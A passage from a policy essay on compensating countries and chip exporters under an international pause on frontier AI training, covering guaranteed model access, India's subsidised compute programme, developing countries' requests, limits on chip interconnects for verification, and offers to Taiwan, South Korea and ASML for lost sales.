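The comparison with the vaccine shortage is imperfect because a dose given to an Indian patient could not also go to a Kenyan one, whereas a model can serve both if there are enough chips. During a pause, companies could do much of this work with chips they had bought for training. Scarcity would therefore give the supplier less reason to withhold access, and the main threats to the guarantee would be security scares and political pressure, which can arise at any time.

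### A reserved share of production

The WHO's members tried to do better in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, with at least half of that donated and the rest sold at affordable prices. According to *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025), poorer countries wanted firm terms because they have usually shared genetic resources without getting the resulting products in exchange.

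The 20% applies to vaccines as they leave the factory. If a company makes 500 million doses in its first three months, the WHO can claim up to 100 million during that time, without waiting for richer customers' orders to be filled. An AI agreement could similarly reserve a share of the computers that serve each model, say 5% at all times. Recipients would then keep their service when demand was high, which a promise of "access" alone would not ensure.

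The agreement has been slow to take effect. Governments left the operating rules to an annex, which they were due to finish for the World Health Assembly in May 2026. In the months before that deadline, they still disagreed about whether everyone who uses the shared data should have to sign a contract. No country can sign the main agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine companies, left the WHO in January 2026. A reserved share also wouldn't by itself stop a government from blocking exports.

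An AI pause agreement should settle such terms before anyone gives something up. If a country stops training on the day it signs, but its rights to a model are left to an annex two years later, it will have to negotiate those rights from a weaker position.

### Making access hard to withdraw

In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues call current access "fragile and reversible" and ask the G7 countries for binding access rights and continuity clauses. A continuity clause sets out what must keep running when something goes wrong. Their short paper doesn't draft one, but the events of June 2026 suggest what such a clause would need.

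The guarantee would have to bind the supplier's government as well as the company. The simplest way is for the government to grant an export licence in the agreement itself, covering named models and all members. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that it is still unsettled under American law whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it when the weights never leave the United States. The agreement would have to settle this, because otherwise a later administration could decide it differently.

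The supplier would still need some power to suspend access in an emergency. If somebody found a way to make a public model design weapons, no sensible government would wait for a committee to approve the suspension. But the suspension could be limited to the dangerous function or to particular users, and a panel from several countries could review it within two weeks. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout the June ban, so a clause guaranteeing the next-best model would have spared most users serious harm. The grounds for suspension should also be narrow, because the guarantee could otherwise shut out the countries most likely to need it, as the nuclear fuel bank does.

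A pause makes access to "the frontier" easier to define. Companies normally release new versions every few months and can offer an ally an older one, as happened to ENISA. With no new frontier models coming out, the agreement could simply list the existing ones. It would also have to stop the owners from retiring them, which companies now do routinely to free up chips.

The payer could back its promise of access with a deposit in a neutral bank. In the earlier example, losing free access for a year reduces the government's benefit from 100 to 55, so the deposit would be 45. The recipient could draw on it in proportion to the length of any cut-off. The deposit costs the payer little as long as the service runs, and a new president couldn't cancel it. A similar deposit would not have kept India exporting vaccines in the spring of 2021, when no realistic penalty would have outweighed the deaths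 at home, but it would have paid for some of the damage.

If the supplier trusts a country with encrypted weights, several states could share control of the keys. Suppose the local system needs a new key every month, and five states, including the supplier, each hold a part, with any three parts enough to produce the key. The recipient could not run the model alone after breaking the rules, but three of the five states would have to refuse their parts to end the service. The supplier would give up a good deal of control, since even if it caught the recipient distilling the model, it would need two other governments to agree before it could cut off access.

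## Subsidised computing for developing countries

A government that relies on a foreign company's model can lose access to it in an evening, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. A country with its own computing power can run any open-weight model, adapt it to local languages, and keep it running whatever the model's developer decides. India already subsidises computing power domestically, on a large enough scale to show who uses the chips and what for.

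### India's subsidised chips

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.2 billion. Computing takes 44% of the budget and datasets about 2%, according to Financial Express's *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). The government mostly relies on cloud companies, which bid to supply chips at fixed hourly prices, rather than buying chips itself. Startups, universities and government bodies rent the chips through a public portal, and the government pays part of the bill.

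A junior minister told parliament in March 2026 that the IndiaAI Mission had 38,231 chips, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Financial Express puts the figure above 45,000 by June. The figures count chips that companies have committed to supply, many of which are idle.

The advertised price is about ₹65 an hour, roughly 75 US cents. When the IT minister launched the scheme, he put the world price at $2.50 to $3, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. This comparison overstates the discount, because ₹65 is the price of the cheaper chips. An analysis on the personal site veda.ng found that the lowest bid for an H100 in May 2025 was ₹134 an hour on a monthly contract, still about half the world price he quoted.

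The usual subsidy is 40%, which would bring an H100 down to about ₹80. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes an unnamed person who claimed that companies training general-purpose models pay nothing. But according to press reports that veda.ng collected, one such company, Sarvam AI, got only the usual 40%. The government covered ₹99 crore of the ₹247 crore cost of 4,096 H100s for six months, and may receive a 1 to 2% stake in the company in return.

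Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to startups and small firms. By August, 237 projects shared 9.3 million chip-hours, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is very little, since 38,231 chips could supply it in about ten days. Sarvam's chips alone would supply about 18 million chip-hours in six months, so the official total presumably leaves out the largest model developers.

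The best figures on use come from a government letter to suppliers that the Economic Times reported and veda.ng repeats. Suppliers had committed 33,099 chips and the government had assigned 12,638 of them to users, who were running 7,418, or 22% of the chips committed. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the low use to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. In October, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that the 14 companies that won bids to supply chips would probably offer computing to global firms.

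A 40% discount doesn't help a startup that can't pay the other 60%. It can also encourage firms that can pay to rent computing worth less to them than its full price. If a firm values an hour on an H100 at ₹90 and rents it for ₹80, the firm gains ₹10 while the government pays ₹54. The firm would have been much better off with the ₹54 in cash. A pause would weaken this argument for cash if it left chips idle.

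Users have complaints besides price. A consultant interviewed in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) objected to a seven-day limit on leases, which can cut off a job before it finishes, and said founders wanted predictable access more than cheaper access. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, pointed to past breakdowns at India's public AI supercomputer and to the small budget for data. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the government should pay for data instead of computing, because competition makes computing cheaper every year without public money, while nobody else will record India's hundreds of languages. A pause might slow the fall in computing prices, but the recordings would keep their value either way.

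### How much of it goes to training

The Indian government doesn't seem to have published how chip-hours are split between training and inference. Abhijeet Kate, the consultant in Singh's article, estimates that training takes around 80% of the chip-hours, while more than 60% of the startups that apply want inference. Both could be true, since one company training a large model can use more hours than hundreds of firms running chatbots. But Kate doesn't explain how he reached his estimate.

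If Kate is roughly right, a strict pause would stop much of what India now subsidises. EKA-1, one of the models the government unveiled in 2026, has 26 billion weights and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, its training took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming the model uses all its weights for every token. MIRI's draft would ban new models above 10^24 FLOP, so India could not legally have trained EKA-1 under it. Yet EKA-1 is far below the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 400 times as much.

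How much India would value an offer of computing therefore depends on the agreement. If a pause only stopped models better than today's best, India could carry on with its national models and would welcome more chips. Under MIRI's draft, most of the extra computing would be useful only for inference and for adapting existing models. Most of the startups want computing for those purposes, but the government has put most of its effort elsewhere.

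### What governments ask for

The UN Secretary-General's report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), has the fullest list of needs. It sorts countries into five levels, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop leading models. Countries at the lowest level need a minimum of skills, computing, data and existing models, as well as a national strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy. For computing, the report suggests a small amount of local capacity plus rented cloud services.

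It proposes a Global Fund for AI with $1 billion to $3 billion to move a group of countries up from the lowest level within two to four years. Split among 50 countries, that would be $20 million to $60 million each. The fund would give grants for specific plans and could tie payments to results. Separately, companies could offer computing credits and training courses through a matching service when recipients request them. Creditors could also cancel debt in exchange for spending on AI, much as Russia paid Ukraine partly by cancelling gas debt.

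At the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025, African governments resolved to set up a $60 billion fund. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in 2024, covers infrastructure, data, skills and investment. The UN report warns that several recent announcements of AI funds didn't identify where the money would come from.

Unlike the Secretary-General, the Group of 77 speaks for developing countries. It is a negotiating bloc of more than 130 of them and usually speaks jointly with China. In its statement to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, the group asked for money, technology, skills and computing. Delegations from 163 countries attended the meeting, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The table compares word counts from the statement by the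 Group of 77 (2026) with the other two lists. The last column draws on the co-chairs' areas of agreement, as given in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

| Need | Words counted in the Group of 77 statement | In the Secretary-General's report? | In the co-chairs' areas of agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | "capacity-building" 5, "skills", "talent" or "human capital" 3 | Yes | Yes |
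| Money | "financing" 5 | Yes | Yes, as investment |
| Technology | "technology" 5, once as "technology transfer" | Yes, as existing models and know-how | Yes |
| Computing | "computing" 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity | "energy" 1 | Yes | No |

Computing is clearly not the Group of 77's main request, although a word count is a crude measure and "capacity-building" is a vague term. In other statements the bloc asks for technology "on concessional and preferential terms" and insists that developing countries must not remain ["mere consumers"](Group of 77) of AI.

 

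None of these documents ranks the requests, and diplomats lose nothing by asking for everything, so the documents can't show whether a government would choose money over chips. But governments would probably dislike an offer that consisted only of access to somebody else's model. The co-chairs reported broad agreement that countries should build "capacity, not access alone". The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, raises concerns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) about dependence on foreign systems, including ones trained on those countries' own data.

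### Electricity, internet and skills

Subsidised computing would help only people who can access it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, estimated in late 2025 that 2.2 billion people were still offline. About 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. The World Bank and partner agencies counted 666 million people without electricity in 2023, about 85% of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Figures on skills are much less complete, but the UN report describes expertise in the lowest group of countries as minimal.

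Some people can benefit from AI without their own internet connection, as when a nurse with a phone consults a model for a patient who has never been online. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) summarises a June 2025 panel at which an OpenAI representative argued for putting AI into services such as WhatsApp, which work on weak connections. Other panellists wanted local computing so that people could build their own systems.

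A rough comparison suggests that in the poorest countries, cash for power lines would often be worth more than subsidised computing. Renting an H100 in India costs about $1.50 an hour, so $100 million would rent roughly 7,600 of them for a year. India's users were running slightly fewer chips than that, in a country of 1.4 billion people. Malawi, with just over 20 million people, could hardly use that many. If connecting a household to electricity costs $1,000, the same money would connect 100,000 households, and the lines would last for decades.

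The comparison is closer if a pause has left chips idle. If the payer can supply the computing for $30 million, the same money would buy 30,000 electricity connections, and a country with a decent network and plenty of programmers might well prefer the chips. Nearly every household in India and Brazil already has electricity, so these countries gain less from new lines and more from computing. A sensible offer would let each government choose between a grant for power or internet projects and a computing allowance that costs the payer the same.

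Funding for electricity would hardly help a secret training project, because a thousand H100s and their cooling use about 1.5 megawatts, which any government could already supply. If the recipient had planned to build the power lines anyway, the funding would free some of its own budget, but so would subsidised computing that replaced planned purchases.

### What ministers want and what citizens gain

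A government might still choose the chips because a new data centre is easy to show to voters, gives the country more independence, and lets officials direct the work to their own departments. Citizens gain if the work leads to a cheaper clinic visit or a tax form in their own language. India's government reports 62 AI prototypes and 20 working systems from its programme, but there is no good measure of how many people those systems have helped.

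Where power is scarce, a local data centre can leave some citizens worse off. The 1.5 megawatts needed to run 1,000 H100s would supply about 26,000 households that each use 500 kilowatt-hours a year. Renting computers abroad avoids this problem, but the country's data is then held outside its borders.

Ministers have some reason to want independence from foreign suppliers. A family can't protect itself against a supplier switching off the hospital's software, so the government has to consider that risk for them. But payers should be wary of treating a minister's enthusiasm for a data centre as evidence that it would do much for the population. They could ask for a plan that states which services the centre will run and how many people will use them, and release later instalments as those people start using the services.

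### The same chips can train

Whoever pays for a data centre has to consider that chips that can run AI models can usually train them too, with only a change of software. Running a model (inference) and training one both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. For each token, inference takes about 2 FLOP per weight the model uses, while training takes about 6 because the chips also work out how each weight should change. Some chips are better suited to inference, including, according to Subbarao, many in India's programme. Training on them is slower but still possible.

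The commentary on MIRI's draft at If Anyone Builds It calculates that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. It assumes that they use a fast, low-precision number format and reach half their theoretical speed, which it calls realistic but optimistic. On these assumptions one H100 would need 11,680 days to reach the prohibited 10^24, and the time falls in proportion as the number of chips rises:

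| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 4,096 (Sarvam's allocation) | 41 minutes | 2.9 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

Less efficient training might take two or three times as long. Even so, an inspector who visited a 1,000-chip centre every two months could easily miss a whole training run. An operator could also cheat by training on a tenth of the chips for four months while the rest handled queries from schools, so monitors would need to know what each group of chips was doing.

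These chips would not quickly produce a frontier model. At the same speed, 1,000 H100s would need 16 years to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, and 10,000 would need about 19 months. A modest gift of chips is therefore more dangerous if the recipient also has better training methods or starts from a strong open-weight model.

### Vouchers, local centres and gifts of chips

A payer could give computing as vouchers to use machines abroad, as a monitored data centre in the recipient's country, or as chips for the recipient to keep.

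| Form | What the recipient controls | Easiest way to misuse it | If the two sides fall out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouchers for computing abroad | Its software and choice of model | Splitting a training run among several accounts | The provider can end the service at once |
| Monitored local data centre | The site, and where its data stays | Expelling the inspectors | The host could seize the chips |
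| Chips given outright | Everything | Moving chips out of sight, or selling them | The recipient keeps them |

Vouchers are the safest option because the chips stay with a provider that the payer can supervise. They also fit the UN report's advice that the least-equipped countries rely partly on the cloud. But the payer would still need to limit what each customer could run. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 hours on an H100 and would cost only about $420,000 at the Indian price. A voucher programme worth millions could cover several such runs, so providers would have to detect when supposedly separate accounts were working on the same model.

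Civil-society groups from developing countries have proposed a shared alternative, which CADE describes as a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. A central hub would coordinate a network of research centres and give developing countries access to public computing. Recipients who helped govern it would have more say than they do as customers of an American company. Inspectors would also have fewer sites to watch.

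A monitored local centre keeps sensitive data in the country and gives local engineers work. Under MIRI's draft, people whose chips had to move there could keep using them remotely. The main risk is that the host expels the inspectors, as North Korea did. With 10,000 chips, it could pass the draft's ceiling in little more than a day, before other governments had agreed on a response. Splitting the chips among several small centres would give other governments more time, provided the host could not quickly move them to one site.

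Giving a country chips outright offers it the most independence but makes the chips very hard to track. According to the commentary, governments could probably find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but it is uncertain whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A recipient could divide 1,000 chips among a dozen buildings, or sell some to a country outside the agreement.

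A small gift could still be reasonable, such as 16 H100s, the number that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. If they generated 10,000 tokens a second with an open-weight model, they could produce about 860,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each day at full load. That might be enough for many of a small country's public services, even with less demand at night. But there is a risk that recipients would pool their chips. Fifty countries with 16 chips each would have 800 in total, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days.

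### Slowing the links between chips

*Article VII* from If Anyone Builds It would let inspectors restrict how fast chips exchange data, so that a data centre could run models but not easily train large ones. Inspectors could also limit the chips' speed or number formats. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Slower links hurt training because chips must constantly combine their results. Suppose a secret run uses 1,000 H100s, in 125 servers of eight, to train a model with 30 billion weights. If each step covers 4 million tokens, the arithmetic takes about 0.7 seconds. Every server then has to send at least 60 gigabytes of updates, at two bytes per weight. At a limit of one gigabit per second per server, this would take eight minutes, making training more than 600 times slower. But a server answering questions at 5,000 tokens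 a second sends only about 20 kilobytes of text a second, less than a thousandth of the limit.

But a developer can reduce how often the servers exchange updates. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results about every 500 steps. In the example, the servers would compute for six minutes and then exchange updates for eight, so the 12-day run would take about 27 days. A run with 125 separate groups would probably learn less efficiently than the test runs with eight groups, but a limit of one gigabit per second is clearly too high. At 10 megabits per second, each exchange would take 13 hours and the run would last about four years.

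A limit that strict would inconvenience honest users. At 10 megabits per second, a 5-megabyte X-ray would take four seconds to reach a server, so each server could receive only 15 a minute. The limit would be a bigger problem for users of large models. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight, and a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so the model has to run across two servers. They would exchange roughly 14 kilobytes for every token, and the limit would hold them to about 90 tokens a second in total. Users could compress the model, usually with some loss of quality, or use newer chips with more memory. Weather forecasters and other scientists, who often need many chips to work closely together, might have to find computing elsewhere.

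Article VII gives no estimate of these costs, which would depend heavily on the limit and the model. A payer should test the restricted machines with the recipient's own software before agreeing on their value as compensation, because computing that a hospital can't use for X-rays is worth much less than its list price.

The limits also need physical protection, because a technician can replace a slow cable with a fast one. Seals and cameras would help, but not if the host expelled the inspectors. The commentary cites an estimate that built-in chip controls strong enough to resist a state trying to cheat secretly would take two to five years to develop.

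Slower links also would not affect work that fits on one server. Eight H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in about 15 days without exchanging data with other machines. A university could therefore still adapt a model to Swahili, but a secret project could just as easily improve an open-weight model by distillation.

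## What chip-exporting countries would accept for lost sales

Subsidised data centres for poorer countries would need chips, so providing computing as compensation could replace some of the orders that chipmakers would lose in a pause. Nobody has asked the exporting countries whether they would prefer such orders to money. The best evidence of what they would accept comes from the export controls on China. Since 2019 the United States and its allies have blocked a growing range of sales to China for security reasons, and the companies and governments that lost business have had to decide what to ask for.

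### Who makes what

American companies, most often Nvidia, design AI chips. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly.

Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips (The Standard, *Taiwan says exports hit record in September on AI demand*). Electronic components and a category that includes servers made up 83% of its exports in October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Taiwan's October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge*, 2026). In South Korea, semiconductors were 51.8% of exports in November (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*). Both export shares include chips for phones and ordinary computers. The Korean data also do not separate AI memory from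 other chips, or higher prices from larger volumes (Soha, *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc*, 2026).

The Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, expects sales of €44 to €45 billion in 2026, according to CNA's *ASML forecasts Q4 sales above expectations on AI chip demand* (2026). Japan depends less on the industry, since chips and chipmaking machines were only about a tenth of its exports in 2024. US exposure is concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or 93% of its total revenue.

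### What the controls did to sales

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Dutch government also began limiting exports of some older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Chinese chipmakers hurried to buy whatever they still could, and ASML's sales to China rose from about €3 billion in 2022 to about €10 billion in 2024.

China still provided 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). These figures imply that its Chinese sales will fall by about €2 billion while its sales elsewhere rise by nearly €14 billion. The end of Chinese stockpiling probably explains part of the fall. ASML also expects to have more orders than it can fill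 in 2027 and 2028, so it can often sell a machine barred from China to another customer, though a customer waiting for EUV machines has limited use for an older one.

In 2020 American rules forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, which had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue the year before. In 2021, the first full year without Huawei, TSMC's revenue rose by nearly a fifth. Hsu (2025) reports in *Exports soar 56％ year-on-year to an all-time high* that by November 2025 Taiwan's reliance on the Chinese market was at a 24-year low, while its exports to the United States had grown by 182% in a year.

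Sudden changes to export controls did more damage. In April 2025 the American government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock it could no longer sell and parts it had promised to buy. Samsung's operating profit fell by more than half in the following quarter. The company partly blamed the restrictions on AI chips for China, but it was also struggling to get Nvidia to approve its newest memory. SK Hynix, which sold most of its high-bandwidth memory to Nvidia, lost much less.

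By late 2026, losing even large sales in China hardly affected Nvidia's total revenue. It stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips there in November, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Those sales were about 2% of its revenue. The same week, new American rules barred advanced chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the bank Jefferies forecast the rules could cut Nvidia's revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said they would have no effect because of a backlog of orders. She had an obvious reason to reassure investors, but the company also forecast record revenue for the next quarter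 without counting any sales of data-centre chips to China.

Other buyers replaced most of the demand lost to export controls, but this is poor evidence of what a pause would do. The controls closed one market while demand from the others was growing very fast, whereas a pause would reduce demand for training chips everywhere at once. Park Sang-hyun, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026), thinks a serious fall in Korean chip exports is unlikely unless AI investment slows sharply or the conflict between the United States and China gets much worse. Taiwan's statistics office already lists stricter American AI regulation among the risks to growth in 2027, according to News.at's *Taiwans Wirtschaft wächst durch KI-Boom um über 13 Prozent*.

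### What exporters asked for and got

South Korea asked for exemptions. Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China that need American equipment, which the US export controls of October 2022 could have cut off. The companies got a one-year waiver and then, in 2023, approval with no end date. The United States revoked that approval in August 2025, effective at the end of the year, and replaced it with licences for 2026. TSMC's factory in Nanjing went through much the same change.

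The Dutch government has mostly asked to decide on export licences itself, case by case. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines in China. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to apply its own controls to their equipment. A Dutch spokesperson called measures of this kind "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). By June, Dutch ministers had been to Washington twice in a short time to discuss the bill (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*).

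The MATCH Act could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales. The company's finance chief estimated that a complete ban on servicing would reduce its revenue by 14 to 15%. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) also describes a complaint that this is unfair, because Nvidia got permission to sell in China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, while ASML faces a ban. An exporter in a pause would presumably compare its terms with its competitors' in the same way.

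No government or company outside the United States appears to have received cash for sales lost to export controls. The closest case is the American CHIPS Act of 2022, which gave TSMC $6.6 billion and Samsung about $4.7 billion in grants for building factories in the United States. Companies that accepted the money promised not to expand their advanced production in China by more than 5% for ten years. South Korea asked the United States to raise the limit to 10%, without success. The companies accepted the restriction, but the grants also helped pay for factories they had other reasons to build.

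In the trade deals of 2025 and 2026, money mostly went from chip-exporting countries to the United States. South Korea promised to invest $350 billion there in return for lower tariffs. It also got a promise that its chips would face tariffs no worse than those on a comparable exporter, in practice Taiwan. Taiwanese companies pledged $250 billion, and those building American chip factories got quotas for importing chips without the new duties. The deals settled a tariff threat and did not compensate anyone for export controls, but they suggest that exporters will pay a lot for secure access to a large market.

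### How far this reveals a preference

Governments and companies repeatedly asked for permission to keep selling, for more time, and for terms as good as their competitors had. They might not want the same things in a pause. Their requests reflected what they thought they could get as much as what they wanted, because nobody offered them a choice between permission and a cheque. Permission costs the American treasury nothing, while Congress would have to approve large payments to a foreign company.

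The exporters also had little power to refuse. American controls can apply to foreign products made with American technology, and both Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Europe's main sources of strategic leverage give it limited influence, even though ASML's machines are hard to replace. South Korea's acceptance of one-year licences therefore doesn't show that it considers them fair compensation.

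Permission to sell is worth nearly the full value of the business while other customers are waiting. If a pause left data centres with more chips than they needed, exporters with permission to sell might have few buyers, and cash would become much more attractive. A pause that needed the exporters' consent would also give them more bargaining power than they had over China, since TSMC or ASML could hold up the whole agreement.

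### If inference chips stay legal

An exporter's loss depends heavily on what it is still allowed to sell. Suppose a chipmaker expects sales of 100 next year, 40 for training and 60 for inference. For every 100 of sales it loses, it avoids 40 in materials, energy and other costs by producing less, so it loses 60 in profit.

| What happens in the pause | Sales | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|
| Governments ban all new AI chips | 0 | 60 |
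| Inference chips stay legal and orders for them hold up | 60 | 24 |
| Inference chips stay legal, but idle training chips take half the orders | 30 | 42 |
| Inference chips stay legal and orders for them grow by half | 90 | 6 |

In the third case, laboratories can switch their training chips to inference when training stops, so they need fewer new ones. The reused chips would compete most with new ones in the first year or two, before they wear out or become too expensive to run. The fourth case could follow if companies and governments used existing models much more widely.

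The base year would be just as contentious. South Korea exported about $17 billion of semiconductors in November 2025 and $63 billion a year later. If a pause reduced this to $40 billion a month, the country could claim a loss of $23 billion a month from 2026, while the payers could reply that it was still earning $23 billion more than in 2025. An average of several years would be fairer to the payers. It would also stop exporters from collecting twice if buyers stockpiled chips before the pause, as Chinese chipmakers did with ASML's machines.

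### Four possible offers

The offers below use the third case in the example, where the exporter sells 30 and loses 42 in profit.

| Offer | What the exporter gets | Cost to the payer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for lost profit | 42 | 42 | Needs a forecast of sales that never happened |
| Guaranteed purchase of the missing 70 | 42 in profit, and its factories stay busy | 70, less the value of the chips | Adds to the stock of AI chips |
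| Permission to sell monitored inference chips | 18 more profit than under a full ban | Monitoring | Worth little without buyers |
| Security or trade commitments | Depends on the threat or tariff they remove | Little money at first | A later government may break them |

Cash is the cheapest way to cover the whole loss. It should cover lost profit, not lost revenue, because a company that makes fewer chips also spends less on materials. The payer must also avoid paying for the same chip twice. If Nvidia claims the full price of a chip and SK Hynix claims the price of the memory inside it, the claims add up to more than the customer would have paid. Governments and workers would also have claims. A payment to TSMC's shareholders, many of them foreign, would do little for a Taiwanese machine supplier or for the government's tax income. Cash paid to the exporting state could reach them, but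 the state would first have to decide how to divide it.

In the example, a purchase guarantee costs the payer 28 more than cash because it also covers materials and energy. That is worthwhile only if the chips are worth at least 28 to the payer. If the payer gives them to developing countries, one payment can compensate both those countries and the exporter. But the surplus of idle chips that caused the exporter's loss would also make extra chips less useful. A guarantee makes more sense once the old chips have worn out, or for suppliers whose factories would be very expensive to stop and restart.

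Private companies already make purchase guarantees. Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, including $203 billion in its 2028 financial year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Much of the recent increase in these commitments is for memory. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company might also pay suppliers in advance to help them expand. In a pause, Nvidia would have good reason to try to cancel some of these orders, and its contracts may allow that if a government bans the product. Governments could promise to pay for the cancelled orders, and only those, for two or three years, which would protect Korean and Taiwanese suppliers while they adjusted.

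The American rules of January 2026 for selling Nvidia's H200 to China are a partial model for permission to sell monitored chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: sales could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, buyers had to follow screening procedures, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, and the United States charged a 25% tariff on chips passing through the country. A pause would need further conditions, such as delivery only to registered data centres that inspectors can visit.

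The H200 case also shows that permission to export may not lead to sales. In six months, the United States approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million AI chips that companies had asked to ship to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing then held back imports to help its own chipmakers, and about 600,000 H200s were left waiting in Hong Kong. An agreement that offers exporters continued sales should therefore also bind importing countries, at least by forbidding them to block monitored chips in favour of domestic ones.

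*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) recommends something similar on a larger scale. Under Egan's proposal, the United States and its closest allies would keep frontier training at home but supply other partners with computing below the frontier, under safeguards. She cites an American plan to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. She aims to keep the American lead over China, and a pause would have a different purpose, but in either case an exporter would like the policy because it could go on selling.

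Security and trade commitments could matter more to Taiwan and South Korea than other forms of compensation. Many people in Taiwan believe that its chip industry gives other countries a reason to defend it, and a government that held this view would be reluctant to shrink the industry for money. A promise of military support might persuade it, though Ukraine's experience with security assurances would make it cautious. Trade promises have been unreliable too. South Korean companies received an approval that was supposed to have no end date, and lost it in less than two years. So even an exporter that preferred trade commitments might want some cash early.

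### Keeping the factories running

Guaranteed purchases would keep skilled engineers employed and factories open, but they could also make the pause more dangerous if it broke down. Suppose the world has AI chips with a total computing power of 20 units, and a fifth of this wears out or becomes obsolete every year. New production then determines how much is left after five years:

| New computing power each year | Stock after five years |
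|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 8 | 33.4 |

If governments guaranteed purchases of 8 units a year, anyone who abandoned the pause could start with two-thirds more computing power than the world had on the day of signing. A guarantee of 4 units would only replace chips that wear out. The agreement could limit purchases to replacements by requiring buyers to hand in old chips with the same total computing power before receiving new ones. It would have to count computing power rather than chips, because each new generation of chips is more powerful.

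Paying to close chip factories shrinks the stock of AI chips every year, and a country that wanted to race again would first have to spend years rebuilding its factories and replacing engineers who had found other jobs. This delay is useful if the pause breaks down, but it is a serious problem if researchers solve the safety problems and governments want to resume, or if closing the factories turns out to have been a mistake. The same factories also make processors for phones, cars and medical equipment, and a large share of the world's supply comes from Taiwan, which is at risk from earthquakes and a hostile China.

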